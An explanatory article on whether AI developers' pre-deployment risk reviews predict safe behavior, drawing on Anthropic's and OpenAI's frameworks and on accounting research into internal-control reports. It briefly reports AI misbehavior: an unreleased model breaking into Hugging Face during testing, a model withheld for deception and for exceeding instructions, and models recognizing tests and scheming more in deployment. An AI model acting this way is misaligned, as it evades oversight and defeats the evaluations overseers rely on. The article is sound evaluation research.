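# Do pre-deployment AI risk reviews predict safe behavior in deployment?

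## What is a pre-deployment AI risk review?

A pre-deployment AI risk review is a developer's assessment of an AI system before releasing it. The developer follows a risk framework, a written set of rules for identifying, testing, limiting and signing off on the system's risks. The leading developers publish their frameworks as standing policies and report findings from each review in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic issued its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Several governments have since made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

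A review informs decisions about a model's future use. Customers and regulators who read a clean report, one that finds no serious weakness, may well infer that the model will behave safely once people use it. Testing that inference requires comparing reviews with later incidents, events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The AI record covers only a few years, but there is a longer record in company accounting. Since 2004, large American companies have had to report each year on the procedures that keep their accounts correct, and researchers have compared those reports with accounting errors discovered later.

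### One review, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the whole review sequence. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. For its review, Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a longer Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Report covers all the models in public use at the time, plus some that only Anthropic's staff use. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any model Anthropic has already analyzed in public, the company must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks.

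The work starts with naming the risks. Anthropic names four:

- help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help with inventing new ones
- sabotage by a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in a high-stakes setting
- automation of research at a speed that could upset the global balance of power.

All four are potential catastrophes. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and separate research, so a favorable Risk Report does not predict whether a model will give bad medical advice or invent court citations. Across the industry, most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026).

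Each threshold describes a capability that calls for stronger protection. For known weapons, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as good, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed contains two normal years of progress, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

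No test score settles whether a model has crossed the research threshold, even though the threshold's arithmetic looks exact. Since 2024, Anthropic has relied on a reasoned case instead of tests specified in advance, arguing that such tests may miss emerging risks. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders can also read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

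In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated four days after METR published, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both documents and notes that both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows both conclusions because Anthropic counts a doubling that it either observes or expects.

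Most of the evidence comes from testing. Anthropic's staff, and outside parties where appropriate, run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which look for deception, sabotage and similar conduct. Capability scores depend heavily on elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, because weak prompting can make a capable model look harmless. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It still judged the risk of having substantially underestimated capabilities to be low.

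Anthropic then judges the safeguards. To prevent weapons misuse, it relies on classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. It also pays outsiders to find ways around them, and it guards the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The decision depends on the risk that remains with these measures in place. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. In case that is wrong, Anthropic also claims that catastrophic harm from such a model is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The wording shows that it has much less confidence in this fallback.

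Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. They must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, are normally told of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

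Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it holds a clear lead in highly capable models, but it remains free to pause at other times. It chose to do so on November 30, when it halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

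OpenAI released its Astra model even though the model might have reached "Critical", the top capability level in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it described a plan to give the most advanced cyber functions only to a group of testers at first, and it released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI relied on added protections to justify the release, so the safety of the launch depended on those protections working.

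The last step is to publish the Risk Report. Anthropic may redact it but must disclose each redaction, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the model has crossed the research threshold and the redactions remove information readers need to judge the conclusions. It must also arrange one whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, though that review may stay private. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may finish after the decision. METR's review of the August report appeared in November.

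System cards can change after release. OpenAI (2026) amended the GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 to add results from updated alignment tests. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. The launch version did not describe these agents, so anyone comparing the card with later events has to specify both the card version and the product involved.

### Four kinds of claim

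A review can contain claims about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, whether its safeguards work, and whether the organization followed its own process. These claims differ in how well they predict behavior in deployment.

A capability claim is mainly a measurement. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. To estimate expected harm from a score, an analyst also needs to know who might attack, which targets they would choose and what steps lie between the AI model's answer and the damage. A high score is therefore not a forecast of harm, but a low score is closer to one, because a developer who concludes that a model cannot do something is assuming that nobody will find a better prompt or tool after release.

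Claims about a model's behavior are forecasts. If a model deceives its users in one test conversation out of a thousand, that rate is useful only to the extent that it holds in real conversations. Anthropic acknowledges an obstacle to this in its August report, listing as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Whether safeguards hold depends partly on people outside the company. Anthropic expects its protections against weapons misuse to keep meeting its own standard, but it declines to guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". As attackers adapt, a forecast that was correct at release can later become wrong, even if the model hasn't changed.

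A claim about process concerns what a developer has already done, so an outsider with access to the records can check it immediately. For example, Anthropic reported in its 2024 self-review that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval it had set. It also commissions an outside review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A developer could fully pass that review and still release a dangerous model. Good process may well be associated with good results, but that hypothesis needs separate evidence.

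An error about a model's capabilities can lead to an error about the safeguards it needs. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in happened before release, so a review timed to the launch would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI has since begun rewriting its safety framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

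### Company frameworks, standards and laws

A company's framework binds only that company, which can rewrite it. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. General standards come from outside bodies and apply to many kinds of organization. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards agency, asks an organization to specify why it is building a system, who has a stake in it and what matters in the setting where people will use it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, describes how to manage AI across an organization, which can hire a certification body to check its arrangements. Neither sets a level of capability at which a developer must hold a model back. Ziosi and colleagues write that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose models.

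Legal requirements are based partly on the company frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York laws. New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

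| Instrument | Who reviews | Who sees the result | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (voluntary) | Company staff; outsiders in some cases | Public, with redactions; fuller text for staff | July 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | The organization itself | Whoever the organization chooses | Published January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | The organization; a certification body if it wants a certificate | Customers usually see the certificate only | Published December 2023 |
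| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Public, through the framework and a report with each new model | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Public, through the framework | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer; an independent auditor from 2028 | Public, through the framework | January 2027 |

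The European, Californian and New York laws also require serious incidents to be reported. There are also proposals for wider outside auditing, including one by Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Developers tend to address their legal requirements and their voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those under the EU Act. In it, OpenAI writes that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic also addresses its legal requirements in separate documents. The same model can therefore go through two reviews that define catastrophic risk differently.

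### The accounting counterpart

Internal controls, as the term is used here, are a company's procedures for preventing or catching errors in its financial reports. For example, one employee might record a sale and another check that the goods left the warehouse. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX 404) requires companies with publicly traded shares to report every year on whether these controls were effective on the last day of the financial year. Executives make this assessment in management's report. At larger companies, an outside accounting firm, the auditor, also examines the controls and gives its own opinion on them. This is separate from the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts are right.

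The most important finding is a material weakness, a control flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. "Material" means large enough to matter to an investor. A company can have a material weakness before anyone makes an error. For example, it may have one if no one checks the warehouse, even if every sale on its books is genuine. If there is even one material weakness, management cannot call the controls effective, and the auditor issues an adverse opinion that they are ineffective.

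Suppose instead that the same company reports effective controls and discovers two years later that some of the sales never took place. It then has to correct its published accounts, which is called a restatement. Researchers can check whether the control report for the misstated year gave any warning.

Management's report corresponds roughly to a developer's own system card or Risk Report, and the auditor's opinion to an outside review such as METR's. A control report under SOX 404 goes further than Anthropic's annual check of procedure, because executives and auditors must judge not only whether staff followed the controls, but also whether the controls work. It is therefore most like a developer's claim that its safeguards work. The comparison is weaker for failures, because a restatement identifies which accounts were wrong and for which years, while an AI incident may involve a model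 that its developer has since updated, running inside another company's product.

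## How could one tell whether a review predicts safe behavior?

To test whether reviews warn of failures, a researcher can sort past releases by what the review found and by whether a serious failure followed. The researcher must first decide how bad a failure has to be, how soon after release it has to happen, and which findings count as a flag, meaning a warning of a serious weakness. The definition of a flag matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with added protections despite its Critical cyber capability. Its review counts as flagged if the researcher goes by capability, but not if they go by the risk that remained.

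### The two-by-two table

Suppose reviewers flag 30 of 200 systems, but nobody acts on the flags and developers release all 200 unchanged. Within a year, 20 of the 200 fail seriously, including 8 of the 30 flagged systems.

| | Serious failure | No serious failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Clean report | 12 | 158 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Four measures come out of the table:

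- Sensitivity is the share of failures that the reviewers had flagged: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- Specificity is the share of trouble-free releases that got a clean report: 158 of 180, or 88%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged releases that failed: 8 of 30, or 27%.
- The failure rate after a clean report is 12 of 170, or 7.1%.

A developer choosing between two methods of review would compare their sensitivity and specificity. A hospital deciding whether to use a model has a single report and wants to know how likely that model is to fail. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that predictive values are more informative for people in the hospital's position. Here, a clean report lowers the hospital's estimate of the chance of failure only from 10% to 7.1%. The estimate would have fallen to 2.4% if the reviewers had caught 16 of the 20 failures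 with the same 30 flags.

The flags do help predict failure. Reviewers who picked 30 releases at random would catch about three of the failures on average, and their chance of catching at least eight would be below 1%. A flagged release has a 27% chance of failing, compared with 10% for releases overall, so in this example a flag is much more informative than the absence of one.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare. These reviewers were right about 166 of the 200 releases, or 83%, but someone who passed every system without looking would have been right about 90% of them. High sensitivity can also be misleading, because a reviewer can reach it by flagging nearly everything. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* discusses a medical test with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%, which means that it detects 98% of the people who are ill but also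 flags 84% of the people who are well.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did badly on both counts. An outside evaluation cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) found that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

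Predictive values also depend on the base rate, which is how common failure is before anyone sees a review. If *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *b* is the base rate, then

positive predictive value = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

failure rate after a clean report = (1 − *s*)*b* / [(1 − *s*)*b* + *c*(1 − *b*)]

*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but when 5% have it, only 19% are. Likewise, if only 1% of releases failed and the invented AI review's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 3% of its flags would be correct, and a clean report would lower the chance of failure from 1% to 0.7%. This many false alarms might still be acceptable if the failure were catastrophic and responding to a flag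 took little time or money.

*Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* addresses a situation doctors often face, in which they know how well a test performs but are unsure how common the disease is. For AI reviews, nobody has reliable figures for sensitivity, specificity or the base rate.

### When developers act on a flag

So far in the example, developers have ignored their own reviews. Suppose instead that they withhold 10 of the 30 flagged releases, and that 5 of those 10 would have failed. The public now sees 190 releases and 15 failures, and reviewers had flagged 3 of those failures. Observed sensitivity drops from 40% to 20%, even though the reviewers flagged the same releases and helped prevent five failures. If developers withheld all 30, observed sensitivity would be zero.

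Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The usual example is bail, as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains that the data for judging a decision system come from the system one hopes to improve. Selective labels also make it harder to learn from experience. In a toy model in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, every accepted case turns out the same way, and a decision-maker who learns only from those cases ends up at the most extreme setting available. A developer that refined its reviews using only released models would likewise have no data on whether it had been right to hold the others back.

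OpenAI created such a case in September 2026, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra ahead of a planned October release. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had launched three other models that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A public record of incidents can build up for those three but not for GPT-6.1 Astra, so no one will learn from deployment whether OpenAI prevented serious harm or reacted to a false alarm.

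A researcher can at least calculate a range for the review's true sensitivity. In the example, if none of the 10 withheld systems would have failed, sensitivity is 3 of 15, or 20%. If all 10 would have failed, it is 13 of 25, or 52%. The true figure is 40%, but the public record isn't enough to narrow the range. Narrowing it would require evidence about the withheld systems, for example from running them in a closed simulation of ordinary use.

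Repairs are more common than cancellations and distort the figures in a similar way. Suppose developers fix and release all 30 flagged systems, and the fixes prevent 6 of the 8 failures. The flagged group then fails slightly less often than the clean group, and a naive reader would conclude that the reviewers had flagged the wrong systems.

| Observed result | Flags ignored | 10 flagged systems withheld | All flagged systems repaired |
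|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 20% | 14% |
| Specificity | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| Failure rate after a clean report | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Failure rate, all releases | 10% | 7.9% | 7% |

Doctors know this pattern as a model becoming a victim of its own success. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. If clinicians respond to its warning with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent the fall, the tool appears to have overestimated the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that if a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after its introduction, that may be a sign that it is helping.

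After its August warning about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If Astra never causes a serious cyber incident, that could mean the added protections worked or that the danger was smaller than OpenAI feared.

A developer could abuse this argument by explaining away any false alarm as a disaster it had prevented. As a partial remedy in hospitals, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they rarely do, prevention cannot explain why the predicted cases didn't occur. A developer could similarly record each flag, the change that followed and the result of a retest. Without such a record, outsiders may not know that there was a flag. Mowshowitz (2026),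 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that tests had found both models easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, and that it then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. If OpenAI had fixed this and published only the final scores, a researcher would have recorded that the review found no problem.

The failure rate after a clean report is the only figure in the table that stays the same however developers respond to the reviews, because nobody withholds or repairs a system that passed. It is also the figure customers most need. But to know whether 7.1% is an improvement, customers have to compare it with how often the flagged systems would have failed if released unchanged, and developers change what happens to those systems whenever they withhold or repair them.

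### Usage, detection and updates

Even when every system is on the market, incident counts can make a safer model look more dangerous because more people use it. If a model with a clean report serves 100 million people and causes 50 incidents, while a flagged model serves one million and causes 5, the clean model has ten times as many incidents but a tenth as many per user. Developers widen the difference in user numbers when they limit access to systems that worry them, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber functions. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, since an agent that works unattended for hours has more chances to do damage than a chatbot answering one question.

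Undetected failures are a second source of error, and incident records have large gaps. If people detected all 8 failures among the flagged systems but only 6 of the 12 among the clean ones, sensitivity would appear to be 57% and the failure rate after a clean report 3.5%, making the review look much better than it was. Such uneven detection is plausible because developers watch risky systems more closely. For example, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use of Astra that involves tools, so it may find misconduct in Astra that it would have missed in an earlier model.

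Some failures do not appear in the table. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, was behind much of the Hugging Face break-in. A researcher who counts only released systems would leave that model out.

Systems also change after their reviews. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and reported that responses falling short of its standards dropped by 65–80%. It published the supporting evaluations 24 days later in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Crediting the August version with the updated model's record would make it look safer than it was. Updates have since come faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in late September 2026, and by October 7 it had published a new card for updated versions, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

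In medicine, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually unstated, because patients and treatments change. For AI, a researcher can treat each version as a separate case and stop counting its incidents when the next version is released. This matches each incident to the review of the version involved, but a version that is live for only two weeks leaves little time for failures to appear.

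### Forecasting, causing and ranking

People who ask whether reviews "work" may be asking whether a review forecasts what will happen, whether it makes developers behave more safely, or whether it correctly ranks systems from safest to most dangerous. A review can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

A flag is a crude forecast because it gives no probability. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers state the rates of misbehavior they expect before release and compare them with the rates users encounter. Suppose a developer predicts 1, 2 and 3 deceptive answers per 10,000 for three models, and the true rates are 10, 20 and 30. The forecasts rank the models correctly, but each is too low by a factor of ten. Conversely, in the example of 200 releases, a forecaster who gave every system a 10% chance of failure would be perfectly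 calibrated overall, because the predicted and actual rates would match, but would be no help in choosing between systems.

Good forecasts don't guarantee safer conduct. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that randomly gave some caseworkers a tool for choosing the best employment program for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. A review that forecasts badly could still do good if staff fix problems because they know reviewers are coming.

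Measuring a review's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it. In New Jersey, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment for bail decisions, but Liu and colleagues caution that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms by prosecutors. The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's review of Astra in the summer of 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, during the review, OpenAI also tightened access controls across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. If Astra behaves well, the review is only one of several possible reasons.

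Random assignment would settle the question. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials in which some hospitals use a prediction model and others do not, though they acknowledge that such trials are costly, slow and sometimes unethical. A regulator could in principle randomly choose which AI releases get an extra outside review. But the trial would be tiny because there are so few frontier developers, and it would be hard to defend skipping a review of a model that might help someone build a weapon. Such a trial seems more practical for lower-risk products.

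Making models safer also may not reduce harm. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that developers focus on hazards, or possible sources of harm, in one component at a time, and that reducing the hazards in each component may not reduce the number of people harmed. Its example is a chatbot user whose very long conversations make the model's safety training less effective. A filter on individual answers addresses the hazard the developer had in mind but may do little for that user.

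A buyer choosing between models cares most about how they rank. OpenAI reported that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is useful evidence for a customer with similar tasks if the difference persists in real use, but it might not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. Scores are also hard to compare over time. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and therefore sees similar scores as a sign of decline.

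### Where the comparison with accounting holds

Accounting researchers face many of the same problems and have far more data, though their situation is similar only in some respects.

| | Internal-control reports | AI reviews | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Management, on its own company | The developer, on its own model | Yes |
| Cases | Thousands of company-years | Dozens of frontier releases | No |
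| Criteria | Law and auditing standards | Mostly the developer's own | No |
| Outside check | Auditor, by law, at larger companies | Mostly voluntary so far | Partly |
| After a flag | The company still publishes accounts | The developer may withhold or alter the model | Partly |
| Evidence of failure | Restatement for named years | Incident, sometimes in a changed system | Partly |
| Reaction to testing | Staff may prepare for the auditor | The model may recognize the test | Partly |

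The best reason to start with accounting is that flagged companies stay in the data. A company that reports a material weakness still has to publish its accounts, and researchers can see whether it later corrects them. The feedback problem is smaller, but it remains because managers repair weak controls and auditors who find weak controls can check the affected accounts more thoroughly.

Sample size matters as much. If reviewers had flagged 8 of 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 22% to 61%. With 2 of 5, it would run from 12% to 77%, which covers nearly everything from a useless review to a good one. If none of 30 systems with clean reports failed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, no better than the base rate in the example. There are also fewer independent cases than releases, because some models are closely related. For example,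 OpenAI reviewed GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to an existing card (*Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). If related models share a flaw that the original review missed, they may all fail for the same reason.

Accounting researchers can also assume that "material weakness" means roughly the same thing at two companies. "Critical" in OpenAI's framework has no agreed counterpart at other developers, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI. The people who apply the criteria also differ. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites some scholars who think companies lack the independence for this work and others who see no realistic alternative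 because companies have most of the expertise. SOX 404 auditors are not fully independent either, since the companies they audit pay them, but they apply criteria that those companies did not write.

A model may recognize a test and behave differently because of it, a problem with no close equivalent in accounting. Employees may also behave better while an auditor is present, but the auditor can examine sales they recorded months before the visit. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a safety limit of 10%. If recognizing tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%. Running the same test more often would make the 5% estimate more precise but would provide no information about the rate in deployment.

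## How often do internal-control reports warn before accounts prove wrong?

Internal-control reports usually give no warning. Researchers find that most companies whose accounts later proved wrong had called their controls effective. The warnings that do appear still have some predictive value, because companies that report a weakness later restate their accounts or face accusations of fraud more often than similar companies that report none.

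### Working back from the failures

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts to correct errors linked to weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in their controls during the period of the misstatement, and that share declined over time. The others and their auditors had told investors that the controls were effective.

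Every company in the sample had both a weakness and a misstatement, so the 32.4% is an estimate of sensitivity. The sample includes no companies with correct accounts, so it can't be used to work out how much a weakness report raises the chance of a restatement. Such a report would be a strong warning if 5% of companies with correct accounts had also reported weaknesses, but worthless if 32% had, and Rice and Weber's figure would be the same in both cases.

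Some companies that never restate have sound controls. Others have weak controls but correct accounts, or errors that nobody has found. At others, an auditor may have spotted the weakness early enough for staff to correct the figures before publication, and the sample would omit these successful warnings. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that do not lead to a restatement. If auditors report those weaknesses more reliably, 32.4% understates how often they report weaknesses in general.

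However, 32.4% is probably too high an estimate of the share of restatements that come with a warning, because Rice and Weber left out restatements that they could not link to a control weakness. Rice, Weber and a third researcher, Wu, later studied 659 restating companies, including some that never acknowledged a weakness. According to the American Accounting Association, a body of accounting scholars, 134 of the 659 (20%) had reported weaknesses beforehand.

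### When the restatement comes first

An adverse opinion counts as a warning only if it came before the accounts proved wrong. US auditing standards treat a restatement as a sign of a material weakness, so a company that announces a restatement in January may well receive an adverse opinion in its next annual report. Auditors also routinely amend earlier control reports after a restatement (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015, *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*). A researcher who ignored the dates would find a strong correlation between adverse opinions and restatements, but in many cases the restatement would have caused the opinion.

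Companies often disclose material weaknesses after their accounts prove wrong. Donelson and colleagues cite a count by Scholz (2014) in which companies did so after 88% of fraudulent restatements. Weisenfeld and Seshi (2014), in *Types of internal control disclosures*, followed up companies that had restated between 2004 and 2006. They found that 42% of these companies noted material weaknesses, including all of those that were restating at the time.

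More recently, regulatory guidance led many special-purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money on the stock market to buy another business, to restate their accounts. The share of finance, real estate and insurance companies that reported ineffective controls rose from 9.5% in 2020 to 18.8% in 2021, and Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022) attributes the rise to those restatements. The 2021 reports therefore can't be counted as warnings of the restatements, because the restatements led to the reports.

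Feng and Li (2010), in *Does SOX Section 404 Curb Material Misstatements?*, excluded cases in which a restatement might have prompted the adverse finding. Companies with weaknesses still restated at more than twice the rate of the others, according to Donelson and colleagues, so the excluded cases do not fully explain the link between weaknesses and restatements. Feng and Li did not separate honest errors from deliberate ones.

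The doubled rate is consistent with Rice and Weber's finding that most restating companies gave no warning. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies report a weakness and that 10% of them later restate, compared with 5% of the other 900. Ten companies then restate after a warning and 45 restate without one, so only 18% of restatements follow a warning even though companies that report a weakness are twice as likely to restate.

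### Adverse opinions and later fraud

Fraud is a harder test than error because the people who commit it try to hide it from the auditor. Donelson and colleagues collected 14,093 auditor opinions on internal controls, 1,488 of them adverse, for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. They looked for accounting frauds that came to light between 2005 and 2010, counting a case if it led to a settled shareholder lawsuit or to action by US authorities that alleged intent. They found 127 frauds, and the accusations named the chief executive or the chief financial officer in 115.

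The researchers counted a fraud only if it came to light between a week and three years after the company filed the auditor's opinion. The average gap was 526 days and the shortest was 40, so the auditors are unlikely to have known about the frauds when they gave their opinions.

The 127 frauds correspond to 225 company-years (one company's opinion for one year) because several annual opinions can precede the same fraud. For example, if a fraud came to light in late 2007, the company's opinions for 2004, 2005 and 2006 may all fall within the three years before it.

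These two units have caused some confusion. The final version of the study, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), reached the same conclusions as the 2015 draft. A press release about it, the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), reported that adverse opinions preceded 36 of the 127 frauds, or almost 30%. But the 36 appear to be company-years. One of the draft's tests used 35 of them and gave a fraud rate of 2.49% among 1,406 company-years, and 35 is 2.49% of 1,406. The right comparison is then with the 225 company-years:

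| | Fraud came to light within three years | No fraud came to light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse opinion | 36 | 1,452 | 1,488 |
| Clean opinion | 189 | 12,416 | 12,605 |
| Total | 225 | 13,868 | 14,093 |

On this count, sensitivity is 16%. It is similar when each fraud is counted only once. The draft reports a correlation between adverse opinions and frauds for that count, and working back from it suggests that about 27 of the 127 frauds, or 21%, had an adverse opinion in the first year counted.

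Fraud followed 2.4% of adverse opinions (the positive predictive value). The press release reports about 8.5%, but that figure comes from dividing all 127 frauds by the number of adverse opinions, even though most of the frauds followed clean opinions.

The table shows a fraud rate of 2.4% after adverse opinions and 1.5% after clean ones. That gap probably understates how well a reported weakness predicts fraud, because companies with weaknesses tended to be smaller, and fraud was discovered more often at large companies. Donelson and colleagues therefore paired company-years that had a weakness with company-years that did not, matching them on year, size, losses, sales growth, mergers, bankruptcy risk and other features. In the 1,406 pairs, fraud was later discovered in 2.49% of the company-years with a weakness and 0.92% of those without, a ratio of 2.7.

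The ratio is uncertain because it depends on only 35 and 13 cases, and a rough 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 5. The comparison group was also unusually clean because it came from companies that never reported a weakness in the sample period, which an investor reading one year's clean opinion could not have known. When the researchers used all 14,093 opinions and adjusted for differences between companies, a weakness raised the chance of a later fraud revelation by 1.24 percentage points, or 78% of the average rate of 1.60%. The increase is given as about 80% or 90% in the press release on the published version.

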